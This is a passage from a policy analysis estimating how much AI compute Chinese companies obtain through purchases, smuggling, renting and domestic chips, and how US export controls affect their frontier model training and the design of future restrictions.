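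The 20% is unlikely to be the share of chips that companies have put into service at all, since four fifths of China's chips would then be in transit, in reserve or in unfinished clusters. That may well be true of some Huawei chips, but it is hard to believe of the Nvidia chips. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the US price. Companies with plenty of good chips lying idle would not pay that. Rented chips are even less likely to sit unused, since the customer pays for them by the hour or under a fixed lease.

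The demand-side method could have given anything from 0.9 to 5.6 million, depending on how one reads its last step. That range is useful for ruling out extreme values, such as 10 million, but it is too wide to do much to confirm an estimate of 2.8 million, even though the two results were close.

### Ownership, location and use

Other published figures for China's share of the world's compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they measure different things. For example, ByteDance uses the American-owned Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. That cluster counts as American if compute is classified by owner, Malaysian if by location, and Chinese if by user.

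| Measure | China's share | Smuggled chips | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | just over 5% | excluded | excluded |
| Located in China, acquired since 2022 (Epoch AI) | about 10% | probably included in part | excluded |
| Available to Chinese companies, about the end of 2025 (ChinaTalk) | about 14% | included | included |

The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies obtained through official channels. By that measure, all Chinese companies together own less compute than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share has been falling. But ownership is a poor guide to who can train a frontier model, because OpenAI and Anthropic, as Epoch AI points out, own hardly any of the chips they use.

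Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes an analysis of where AI compute is located, based on customs records. These records are informative because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This agrees fairly well with ChinaTalk's figures, in which the three channels inside China add up to 9% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide through 2025. The agreement is not evidence about rented compute, which is the least certain part of ChinaTalk's total.

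Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026) adds that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Because China has only 10% of the compute, its average chip has about half the arithmetic speed of the average chip elsewhere, as one would expect if the controls push buyers toward weaker chips. The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't show that Chinese companies are getting less, because some of them rent compute in the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that these companies may even build data centers there and use them from abroad.

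All these counts go out of date quickly. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that growth continued through 2026, Chinese companies would need more than 9 million H100e by the end of that year just to keep a 14% share.

### An illustrative leakage rate

To judge how well the controls work, one has to compare the total of 2.8 million H100e with the compute Chinese companies would have had without the controls, which nobody has measured. The calculation below is an illustration based on two assumed values, not an estimate of the true rate.

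Without controls, Chinese companies would have bought an assumed 4.5 million H100e from abroad by the end of 2025. They legally bought 0.46 million, so the controls denied them 4.04 million. Smuggling and renting supplied 1.48 million. If the controls caused all of this smuggling and renting, the leakage rate is 1.48 / 4.04, or 37%, and the net restriction is about 2.6 million H100e.

Using Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100e for smuggling and counting all Chinese-made chips as a response to the controls raises replaced compute to 0.66 + 1.03 + 0.90 = 2.59 million H100e and the leakage rate to 64%. The table repeats both calculations for assumed purchases of 3.0 million.

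| Assumed purchases without controls (H100e) | Compute denied | Leakage through smuggling and renting | Leakage with Epoch AI's smuggling figure and all Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million | 4.04 million | 37% | 64% |
| 3.0 million | 2.54 million | 58% | 102% |

The 102% figure, which would mean that the controls backfired, depends on the assumption that China would have made no AI chips without the controls. That assumption is surely wrong. Prices also suggest a rate well below 100%, at least recently. If buyers could easily replace the chips they were denied, they would not be paying five or six times the US price for a B300 server.

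The calculation treats H20s as compute that the controls allowed, although many buyers took them only because they couldn't get anything better. Counting them as replacements raises the leakage rate from 37% to 40%. In memory bandwidth, however, the 1.5 million H20s match nearly 1.8 million H100s. If the other chips have about the same balance of memory and arithmetic speed as an H100, the leakage rate measured in memory bandwidth is about 76%. The same purchases therefore replaced much more of China's lost inference capacity than of its lost training capacity, though displacement can turn some of that inference capacity into training capacity.

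### What Chinese companies would have bought

China's share of Nvidia's sales before the controls is the most obvious evidence for choosing between 3.0 and 4.5 million. Epoch AI estimates, partly from Nvidia's disclosures about its Chinese revenue, that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before October 2022. Their share may have been higher in 2023, when they bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s, or up to 24% of the more than one million AI chips Nvidia sold. But buyers who expected tighter rules had a reason to stock up that year.

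These percentages apply only to chips that a Chinese company might have bought. Of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025, almost 4 million are Google's own chips and about 0.7 million are Huawei's, so at most about 15 million remain. A share of 10% to 20% would be 1.5 to 3.0 million H100e, and 24% would be 3.6 million. To reach 4.5 million, Chinese companies would have had to buy 30%, a larger share than they seem to have bought at any time before the controls tightened. This evidence favors the lower assumption, though even that may be too high.

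If purchases were only 1.5 million, smuggling and renting would give a leakage rate of 142%. A company has little reason to smuggle chips it could buy legally, so a rate that high would suggest that much of the renting had other causes.

Lack of money may also have held purchases down. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that limited capital, as well as export controls, constrains Chinese AI developers. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's conversion of the Supermicro servers implies a price of nearly $18,000 per H100e. At that price, 3.0 million H100e would cost about $53 billion and 4.5 million about $80 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the rest could probably have afforded the smaller sum between them over four years. The larger sum would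 have been difficult to afford, although companies with better chips might have earned more from AI and raised more money.

Demand since then supports a higher number. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, or two million H100e, in a single round of orders by January 2026. But the controls had held back some of that demand for years, so it can't simply be projected onto earlier years.

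Chinese companies would also have had to compete for supply. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production now limits how fast anyone can add compute. If Nvidia couldn't make more chips, every H100 sold to Alibaba would have been one fewer for Microsoft or Meta, and all three would have paid more. The number Chinese companies got would then have depended on how Nvidia divided its chips among buyers.

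### What the aid studies add

Rented chips don't appear in Chinese customs records or on any list of what Chinese companies own, just as trainers supplied by an aid donor don't appear in the recipient government's accounts. In the aid studies, treating this off-budget aid as if it were in the accounts made governments seem to divert more than they did. Overlooking rented chips has the opposite effect and makes leakage seem lower than it is. A researcher who counted only foreign chips inside China would find 0.45 million H100e of smuggled replacements for the 4.04 million denied, a leakage rate of 11%, and would conclude that the controls worked very well.

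Economists also try to subtract what the recipient would have done anyway, which the higher leakage rates above don't do. Suppose that a quarter of the renting and three quarters of the Chinese production would have happened without controls. Both fractions are guesses. With Epoch AI's smuggling figure, the replaced compute then falls from 2.59 to 1.66 million H100e. The leakage rate falls from 64% to 41% if purchases would have been 4.5 million, and from 102% to 65% if they would have been 3.0 million. Subtracting this compute therefore matters about as much as the choice between the two purchase figures.

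Comparing China before and after October 2022 would not solve the problem, because much of the later growth in renting and Chinese chipmaking would probably have happened without the export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and companies everywhere began to want far more compute.

A regression on aid data estimates the effect of one more dollar, whereas the rates above are averages over more than three years of changing rules. The next restriction could leak more or less than the average. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effect of future restrictions. In its model, if the US government shut down smuggling and unregulated renting and withdrew the H200 licenses, the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese companies would be 12 instead of 6 in 2027. Assuming that the American total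 is the same in both cases, those three channels would provide half of the compute available to Chinese companies that year. In ChinaTalk's count, smuggling and renting already provide 52%.

By 2030 the result depends mostly on how fast China expands its own chip production.

| US policy in Rhodium's scenarios | Ratio in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Ratio in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
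| Renting allowed through large American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement and no H200 licenses | 17 | 5 |

In either column, strict enforcement leaves Chinese companies further behind. But this comparison holds Chinese production fixed, and Nvidia argues that restrictions speed it up. If strict enforcement moved China from slow to fast growth, the right comparison would be between the top left and bottom right cells. The ratio is 5 in both, so by 2030 leakage would have cancelled the whole effect of the stricter policy. Nobody knows whether enforcement would affect Chinese factories that much, and the bottlenecks in memory and working dies make it doubtful. If it did, a government that counted only smuggled and rented chips would miss the effect.

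### Data for a proper estimate

Better data on renting would improve the estimates most, because renting is the largest channel and the cloud companies already know who pays them. ChinaTalk calls for a rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, and for a way to make Nvidia report to the government who uses its chips in Southeast Asian data centers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, August 2026) reported that a US agency had begun to map how Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad. Even one published total for each country would be much better than a simulation with a guessed multiplier for undiscovered leases.

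Customs data could narrow the range of smuggling estimates if researchers looked at unit prices as well as totals. A gap between two countries' trade records may consist largely of ordinary servers, which anyone can legally sell to China. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the Malaysian and Indonesian shipments by the number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price that only AI servers reach. The average price rose sharply in 2026. These prices don't identify the chips inside, but they rule out ordinary servers as the explanation for the gap.

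How much compute Chinese companies would have bought without the controls is harder to estimate. Nvidia's order books from before each rule would show what Chinese customers wanted and then could not buy, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has the license applications it refused. The orders may overstate demand, since a company that fears a ban may order more than it needs, and the refused applications understate it, since a company that expects a refusal doesn't apply. Chinese companies' internal budgets would be better evidence, but American researchers are unlikely to see them.

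Researchers would also need to observe how companies respond when one channel closes and the others stay open. The November 2026 rule could provide such a case, since it exempts recommender systems and so affects some leases much more than others. If the government recorded existing leases before the February 2027 deadline, researchers could then track whether each customer bought Huawei chips, moved to an American data center, paid a smuggler or used less compute. With enough customers, they could estimate how much restricted compute is replaced across the whole country instead of assuming a figure.

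## Whether the shortage limits frontier training

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100e, in theory enough to train one of the largest American models in under a week. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek's H800s each averaged about 340 trillion operations per second in training V3. At that rate, 2.8 million H100e would take six days to train Grok 4.

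No Chinese developer could have done this, because the chips belonged to many companies, were spread across many data centers in several countries and were mostly being used for other work. Pretraining a model like Grok 4 requires tens of thousands of fast chips for months, usually in one place, and experiments require more. The national total therefore matters less than how much compute one developer can bring together.

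### The largest data centers

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that the campus runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equal to 81,000 H100e. That is about 7% of the 1.1 million H100e at Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is now the world's largest.

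Cottier and Bye got their figure from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and used the amount of heat these could remove to work out how much power the servers could draw. They used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips filled the racks. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, or roughly 3% to 13% of Colossus 2, so the gap is large even at the top of the range.

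Horinger may not be the largest Chinese site. Cottier and Bye name only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it, but Epoch AI's database of data centers lists a third, Alibaba's Zhangbei, at 130,000 H100e, which would still be only 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Neither Horinger nor Colossus 2 serves just one developer. Huawei probably serves many customers at Horinger, and SpaceX shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

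The table shows how long it would take to repeat Grok 4's training on different amounts of compute, at the efficiency DeepSeek reached with V3.

| Compute | H100e | Days to repeat Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 15 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 130,000 | 131 |
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 210 |
| Tencent's lease in Japan | 34,000 | 501 |

A Chinese developer with sole use of Horinger could therefore match the compute of a leading American run from 2025 in about seven months, if Huawei's chips trained as efficiently as DeepSeek's H800s. But American developers now have larger clusters, and a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2 would take more than three years at Horinger.

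The gap will probably widen. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest then was a Google data center in Nebraska with 80,000 H100e, about what Horinger reached two years later. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100e in early 2028. By then, Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have 3.7 million.

DeepSeek may soon have a large cluster of its own. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia. Each chip is equivalent to about half an H100e, so together they would provide roughly 80,000 H100e, as much as Horinger has today.

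Much larger sites exist just outside China. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Malaysia had about 280,000 H100e in early 2026, and Epoch AI expected it to reach 490,000 by October. Epoch AI doesn't list its users. If Chinese developers can rent a large part of such a campus, the size of data centers inside China limits them much less. This is one reason the November 2026 rule on renting could matter so much.

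### The largest known training runs

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute cover models released through December 2025. The table also gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Model | Released | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 125.8 |
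| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 136.5 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 145.1 |

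Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run in the table, used about a thirtieth of the compute of Grok 4, less than a quarter of GPT-5's, and less than OpenAI used for GPT-4 two and a half years earlier. These gaps are what one would expect if a chip shortage limited Chinese training.

However, Qwen3-Max did not need a very large cluster. At DeepSeek's efficiency, 10,000 H100e could have trained it in 51 days. Tencent has leased more than three times as much compute from one Japanese provider, so a company of Alibaba's size could presumably have found enough chips for a larger run. Alibaba may have needed those chips to serve customers or run experiments, or judged that a larger model wasn't worth the money, but the size of its largest run doesn't show which.

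Chinese models have since grown. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2. No one has published a reliable figure for its training compute. If the weights used per token and the amount of training text grew in proportion to the total number of weights, K3 took about eight times as much compute as K2 Thinking, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That would take about 12,500 H100e three months. This estimate is a guess, but it suggests a single large lease could support such a run.

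Some developers also claim to have done large training runs on Chinese chips. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, chips from Huawei and its Chinese competitors can already replace Nvidia's in training as well as inference, though probably at a higher cost. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years because of software problems.

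### What Chinese developers have said

In 2024, DeepSeek's chief executive named bans on chip shipments as the company's main problem, and others have since made similar complaints. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese technology leaders were playing down hopes of overtaking the United States. At a conference in Beijing that month, Justin Lin, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers took up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to research.

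The most specific statement is about Moonshot, which usually leaves six months between major releases but expects to leave twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each release takes a fixed amount of compute and nothing else sets the pace, doubling the interval means losing half of the compute. In ChinaTalk's national count, 36% of compute is rented abroad. Losing that share would lengthen the interval from six months to a little over nine, so Moonshot seems to depend on rented chips more than the average Chinese company does.

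The forecast comes from unnamed people, and a Chinese developer that wants the rules loosened has a reason to stress the damage they do. It also assumes a complete cutoff, but the November rule allows small leases and lets the Bureau of Industry and Security license larger ones. Moonshot could replace some of the lost compute with Huawei or smuggled chips. Still, the forecast is about training, unlike most evidence on the shortage.

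Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already behind schedule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026. One person told reporters that the new limits on renting could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The same person partly blamed the delay so far on American companies' efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

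*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company put off selling its AI chips abroad in September. This is good evidence that Chinese buyers want more chips than Huawei can make, but they may want them mainly for inference.

### How far Chinese models lag behind

If the shortage held back training, Chinese models should be worse than American ones. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier of its index since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

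The lag is the time between an American model reaching a given score and a Chinese model reaching it. For instance, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 144.6 in March 2025, and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.3 in late July, nearly four months later. The lag is uncertain because the scores are. The interval for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2, a range of about six points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range equals more than five months of progress.

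For 2026, the closest available figure is the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes the same figure to a report by Mozilla. The comparison is useful because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some leading Chinese models are closed.

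At 14 points a year, a gap of 8 points would take seven months to close. The same gap can correspond to a four-month lag only if the frontier has been rising faster in 2026, or if the two averages cover slightly different models. When progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in ability stays the same.

Other comparisons give very different impressions. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the top Chinese model only 2.7% behind the top American one. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

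But developers choose which benchmarks to publish, and many models score near the top of the easier ones. American and British government institutes tested K3 on cyberattacks, including a benchmark in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). This gap may matter more to officials than an average over many benchmarks, because the 2023 chip rule named cyberattacks as one of its concerns.

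### Better algorithms narrow the lag

Even an exact figure for the lag would be a poor measure of the controls' effect, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each chip. The updated DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4 and scored almost 11 points higher. Kimi K2 Thinking used about one eightieth as much as Grok 3 and also scored higher. Z.AI says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion weights, match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

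A simple model shows how such improvements affect the lag. Suppose the leader has r times as much compute as the follower, both use the same methods, and each one's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. Effective compute here means the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

lag in years = log r / log g

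If both triple their compute each year by adding chips, and better algorithms triple what each chip can do, g is 9. If algorithms instead improve ninefold a year, g is 27.

| Leader's compute relative to the follower's (r) | Lag when g = 9 | Lag when g = 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| 4.5 times | 8 months | 5.5 months |

In this example, doubling the follower's chips shortens the lag from twelve months to eight. Faster algorithmic progress does the same without any extra chips. A restriction that halved Chinese compute would therefore add about four months to the lag when g is 9. That is less than the uncertainty in DeepSeek-V3.2's score, so the controls could be working well without a detectable effect on the lag.

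The model assumes that new methods reach Chinese developers immediately and that ability depends only on effective compute, but neither assumption is quite true. If American companies kept their best methods secret, the lag would be longer, but the controls would not be the cause of the extra lag.

### Distillation

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The developer in the earlier example wanted a million worked solutions, and its own model had to make ten million attempts to produce them. If a stronger American model succeeds half the time, it needs only two million attempts. At 10,000 tokens per attempt and an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, those attempts cost $200,000.

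Not generating the attempts at home saves only about 40,000 H20-hours of chip time. The larger benefit is that the stronger model can solve problems that the developer's own model could not solve in any number of attempts. The stronger model's American developer has already run the experiments and reinforcement learning that made this possible, and American chips generate the answers. Counts of Chinese companies' compute include none of this.

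A developer that uses distillation still has to pretrain a model capable of learning from the stronger model's answers, and an American company has to release that stronger model first. Distillation therefore helps a developer stay close to the leading American companies much more than it helps it overtake them.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. In talks with the United States that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

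Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. An unnamed US official called distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

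American officials have an interest in attributing the narrowing gap to distillation because it lets them argue that the chip controls haven't failed, while Chinese developers would rather take credit for their own research. The documents show that distillation is widespread, but not how much worse Chinese models would be without it. Z.AI's delay suggests that distillation matters for at least one flagship model.

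In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose separating what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what they get from the United States through means such as smuggled chips and distillation. This is a better way to think about the controls than a single lag, because a seven-month lag that depends on American outputs could grow quickly if American companies learned to block distillation.

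This could in principle be tested in 2027. If American companies' safeguards keep improving and distillation is as important as the US official believes, Chinese models should fall further behind. But the limits on renting take effect at the same time, so either the safeguards or the limits could explain a longer lag.

### Three readings of the evidence

If the controls bind, Chinese developers would train larger models or release them sooner with more chips. Their largest training runs should then be much smaller than American ones, buyers should pay well above US prices for good training chips, and developers should expect delays when they lose a source of compute. The evidence fits all three predictions. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that selling three million H200s to China in 2026 would help Chinese developers close the gap, which also assumes that a lack of chips is holding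 them back.

The main problem with this view is that the lag did not grow in 2026, even as American data centers pulled ahead. Zhangbei had more than a quarter as much compute as the largest American site in January 2026, but only about an eighth by November. Better algorithms and distillation could explain why the lag did not grow. Developers also trained many of the models released in 2026 on older clusters, so the effect of the newer data centers may not have appeared yet. Lower revenue could also explain part of the shortage. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably train smaller models even if they could buy any chip.

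Developers might instead protect training and let their users bear the shortage. They would then ration their services or charge more for them, compete hardest for inference chips, and keep releasing models on time. Chinese companies' orders for three million RTX PRO 5500s, mainly for inference, fit this pattern well. So does the Chinese government's policy of letting companies buy some H200s for training while steering inference to Chinese chips.

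Lin's statement and the expected delays at Moonshot and Z.AI count against it. A more basic objection is that compute is fungible. A company short of inference chips can move chips over from training, and should do so until one more chip is worth as much in either use. A shortage of chips for serving users then becomes a shortage for training too. The two shortages can stay separate only to the extent that the chips suit different work, as H20s and H800s do, and reinforcement learning weakens even that separation because it needs so much inference.

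Those who think the controls barely constrain China would expect Chinese models to be about as good as American ones and Chinese developers to care little about losing access to restricted chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that China has reached parity in AI models, although the G7 and its partners dominate in chips and cloud computing. The Stanford figure and K3's results on ordinary benchmarks support their judgment of parity.

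K3's cyberattack results do not fit the view that the chip shortage has little effect on frontier training, and Moonshot's forecast is hard to explain if the company doesn't need restricted chips. Nor would anyone pay five or six times the US price for a B300 server if they could do without restricted chips. Chinese developers reached near-parity partly by using rented and smuggled chips and the outputs of American models, so their progress may show that the controls leaked rather than that compute doesn't matter.

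The evidence best fits a weak form of the view that the controls constrain Chinese developers. The shortage seems to delay them by months rather than years, and it hasn't stopped them from training competitive models. It is unknown how much of the delay is due to the controls and how much to a lack of money.

Moonshot's next releases may help show whether the shortage limits frontier training. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release a successor to K3 in January 2027, before existing leases have to comply with the new rule, and another model in July. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases a much better model in July, chips matter less to it than its forecast implies.

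## When a targeted restriction works

A restriction limits frontier training only when the buyer can't get the same training done some other way. If Moonshot could easily replace its overseas chips, it would have no reason to expect a delay. In the two-chip model, permitted chips help mainly by taking over inference, which frees restricted chips for training. The number they can free is at most the smallest of three quantities: the restricted chips the developer has (R), the restricted chips it needs for inference (D), and the number of restricted chips whose inference work the permitted chips can do (βP).

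chips freed ≤ min(R, D, βP)

Displacement stays small if any one of these is small. Governments can't do much about D, which grows as the developer gains customers and uses more reinforcement learning. But they can keep the buyer from getting restricted chips, or make sure permitted chips are bad at inference.

### The buyer's stock and the permitted chip

By the end of 2025, Chinese companies as a group had plenty of restricted chips to free for other work. They had legally bought 217,000 H100e of older chips before the government restricted them, and ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggling and renting add about 1.5 million. Slow rulemaking on the H800 contributed to this supply. The restriction on the B200 was better timed. Chinese companies could never buy that chip legally, so an H20 can free a B200 only if the company has smuggled or rented one.

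The permitted chip also has to be poor at every task used in training, which now includes generating text as well as adjusting weights. The H20 does not meet this condition because it is fairly good at generating the many long answers that reinforcement learning requires.

A limit on memory bandwidth would cover chips like this. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as six senators introduced it in April, would require a license for any data-center chip with memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, however slow its arithmetic. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s. A chip just under the limit could run memory-bound inference at most 42% as fast as an H100. To avoid the license requirement, it would also need slow links, because the bill sets a limit of 1,700 GB/s on memory and link bandwidth combined.

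The bill exempts chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centers. If this exemption covers the RTX PRO 5500 workstation card, the new limit would not apply to a chip that Chinese companies have ordered by the million.

### How strongly other supply responds to price

Each smuggled or rented H100 adds one to R, so a ban can also fail because the higher prices it causes bring out more of them. Suppose buyers had Q chips in all before the ban, of which O came from sources that the ban doesn't touch. Let η be the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and ε the percentage by which the other sources expand. For moderate changes,

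leakage rate = (ε × O) / (ε × O + η × Q)

The size of the ban cancels out. What matters is how readily other sellers expand compared with how readily buyers give up.

In an invented example, a market has 100 chips, of which 20 are rented, 10 smuggled and 10 Chinese-made, and η is 1. If a 1% price rise increases the supply of rented chips by 3%, smuggled chips by 1.5% and Chinese-made chips by 0.5%, ε × O is 60 + 15 + 5 = 80, and the leakage rate is 80/180, or 44%. If the government also closes off renting, the rate falls to 17%, whereas closing off smuggling instead lowers it only to 39%.

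Renting probably responds the most. A Malaysian operator can order another thousand servers at roughly the world price, while a Chinese memory factory can't quickly make more HBM, however much its customers offer. The high price of B300 servers in China supports the claim about HBM. The condition therefore holds for Chinese-made chips for the next year or two. It did not hold for renting before the November 2026 rule, and nobody can yet tell whether it does now.

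### Use, location and the cost of evasion

Restricting where chips are located can't stop a developer in Beijing from using one in Johor. Officials can restrict how chips are used instead, but if the rule applies only to permitted chips, the buyer can comply by using those chips for harmless work and training on its others. To prevent that, officials would have to set conditions on all of the buyer's chips, much as a donor might require a government to add aid to its existing spending. The November rule comes close for large leases, which need a license for almost any AI work, but its exemption for recommender systems leaves a gap.

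Evasion must also cost more than it earns. The asking price of a B300 server in China is at least five times the US price. At five times the US price, customs officers would have to seize 80% of shipments to eliminate the smuggler's profit. If they seized none and investigators traced a quarter of all deals, the penalty would have to be 16 times the US price of the goods. Smugglers receive less than the asking price because dealers take a share, but current enforcement is still far below these levels.

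This condition conflicts with the one about supply. If other sources add little supply, the price in China rises, and smugglers earn more on each chip they get through. A government that tightens its other controls therefore has to spend more on catching smugglers to maintain the same deterrent.

### A limit on type against a limit on quantity

Suppose officials will let a developer buy a fixed amount of compute, measured in H100e, either as chips like the H20, with α at 0.15, or as general chips that match an H100 at everything. The developer again has 100 restricted chips and an inference load of 50. The table shows how much training compute it ends up with, counted in restricted chips.

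| Permitted compute | Supplied as general chips | Supplied as H20s, β = 0.42 | Supplied as H20s, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 H100e (30 H20s) | 54.5 | 62.6 | 86 |
| 18 H100e (120 H20s) | 68 | 100.1 | 111.8 |
| 60 H100e (400 H20s) | 110 | 142.1 | 153.8 |

The H20s give the developer more training compute in every row, because an allowance measured in H100e doesn't include their fast memory. The advantage grows until the H20s handle the whole load, then stays at D × (1 − α/β), which is 32 or 44 restricted chips here.

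Comparing chips at equal cost is fairer, because developers have budgets. Six H20s cost Gao and colleagues about as much as two H800s, so the price of 30 H20s would buy about 10 general chips and bring training compute to 60. Buying the H20s instead yields more training compute if β is above one third. Once the H20s cover the whole serving load, though, another three add only 0.45 to training compute, compared with 1 for a general chip at the same price. A limit on chip type therefore works best against a company that is buying on a huge scale or has few users to serve, and worst against one that needs only enough permitted chips to free its restricted ones for training.

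More generally, as long as there is still inference for them to take over, P inference-leaning chips add more to training than Q general ones whenever β × P is larger than Q. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s under the old limit on type, and IFP estimated that the January 2026 cap would allow up to about a million H200s and similar chips. With those numbers, the break-even β is 0.67, close to the top of the range of 0.42 to 0.68 from Gao and colleagues' mathematics test. So the cap would probably allow more training than the H20s did, even on the generous assumption that every H20 freed restricted chips. The H200's faster memory makes the comparison still less favorable to the cap. A cap of 500,000 might have held back training more than the limit on type did. In practice, the Chinese government has let in far fewer than 500,000 H200s.

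### Six designs and their legal status

| Design | What it narrows | What it leaves open | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold by chip type | Purchases of the best chips | Weaker chips and all three other channels | In force since 2022; a statutory ban on Blackwell-class chips is before Congress |
| Limit on volume | Purchases of permitted chips | Smuggling, renting, Chinese production | In force for H200-class chips since January 2026 |
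| Controls on HBM and chipmaking equipment | Chinese production | Imports, smuggling, renting | In force; the MATCH Act would extend them |
| Rule on end use | Large leases abroad | Small leases, recommender systems, US data centers | In force since November 19, 2026, with time for existing leases to comply |
| Location checks | Smuggling | Renting and legal purchases | Nvidia plans to require them of some customers; the Chip Security Act is before Congress |
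| Identity checks on cloud customers | Disguised leases | Middlemen whom nobody detects | Required in some cases, with no general rule |

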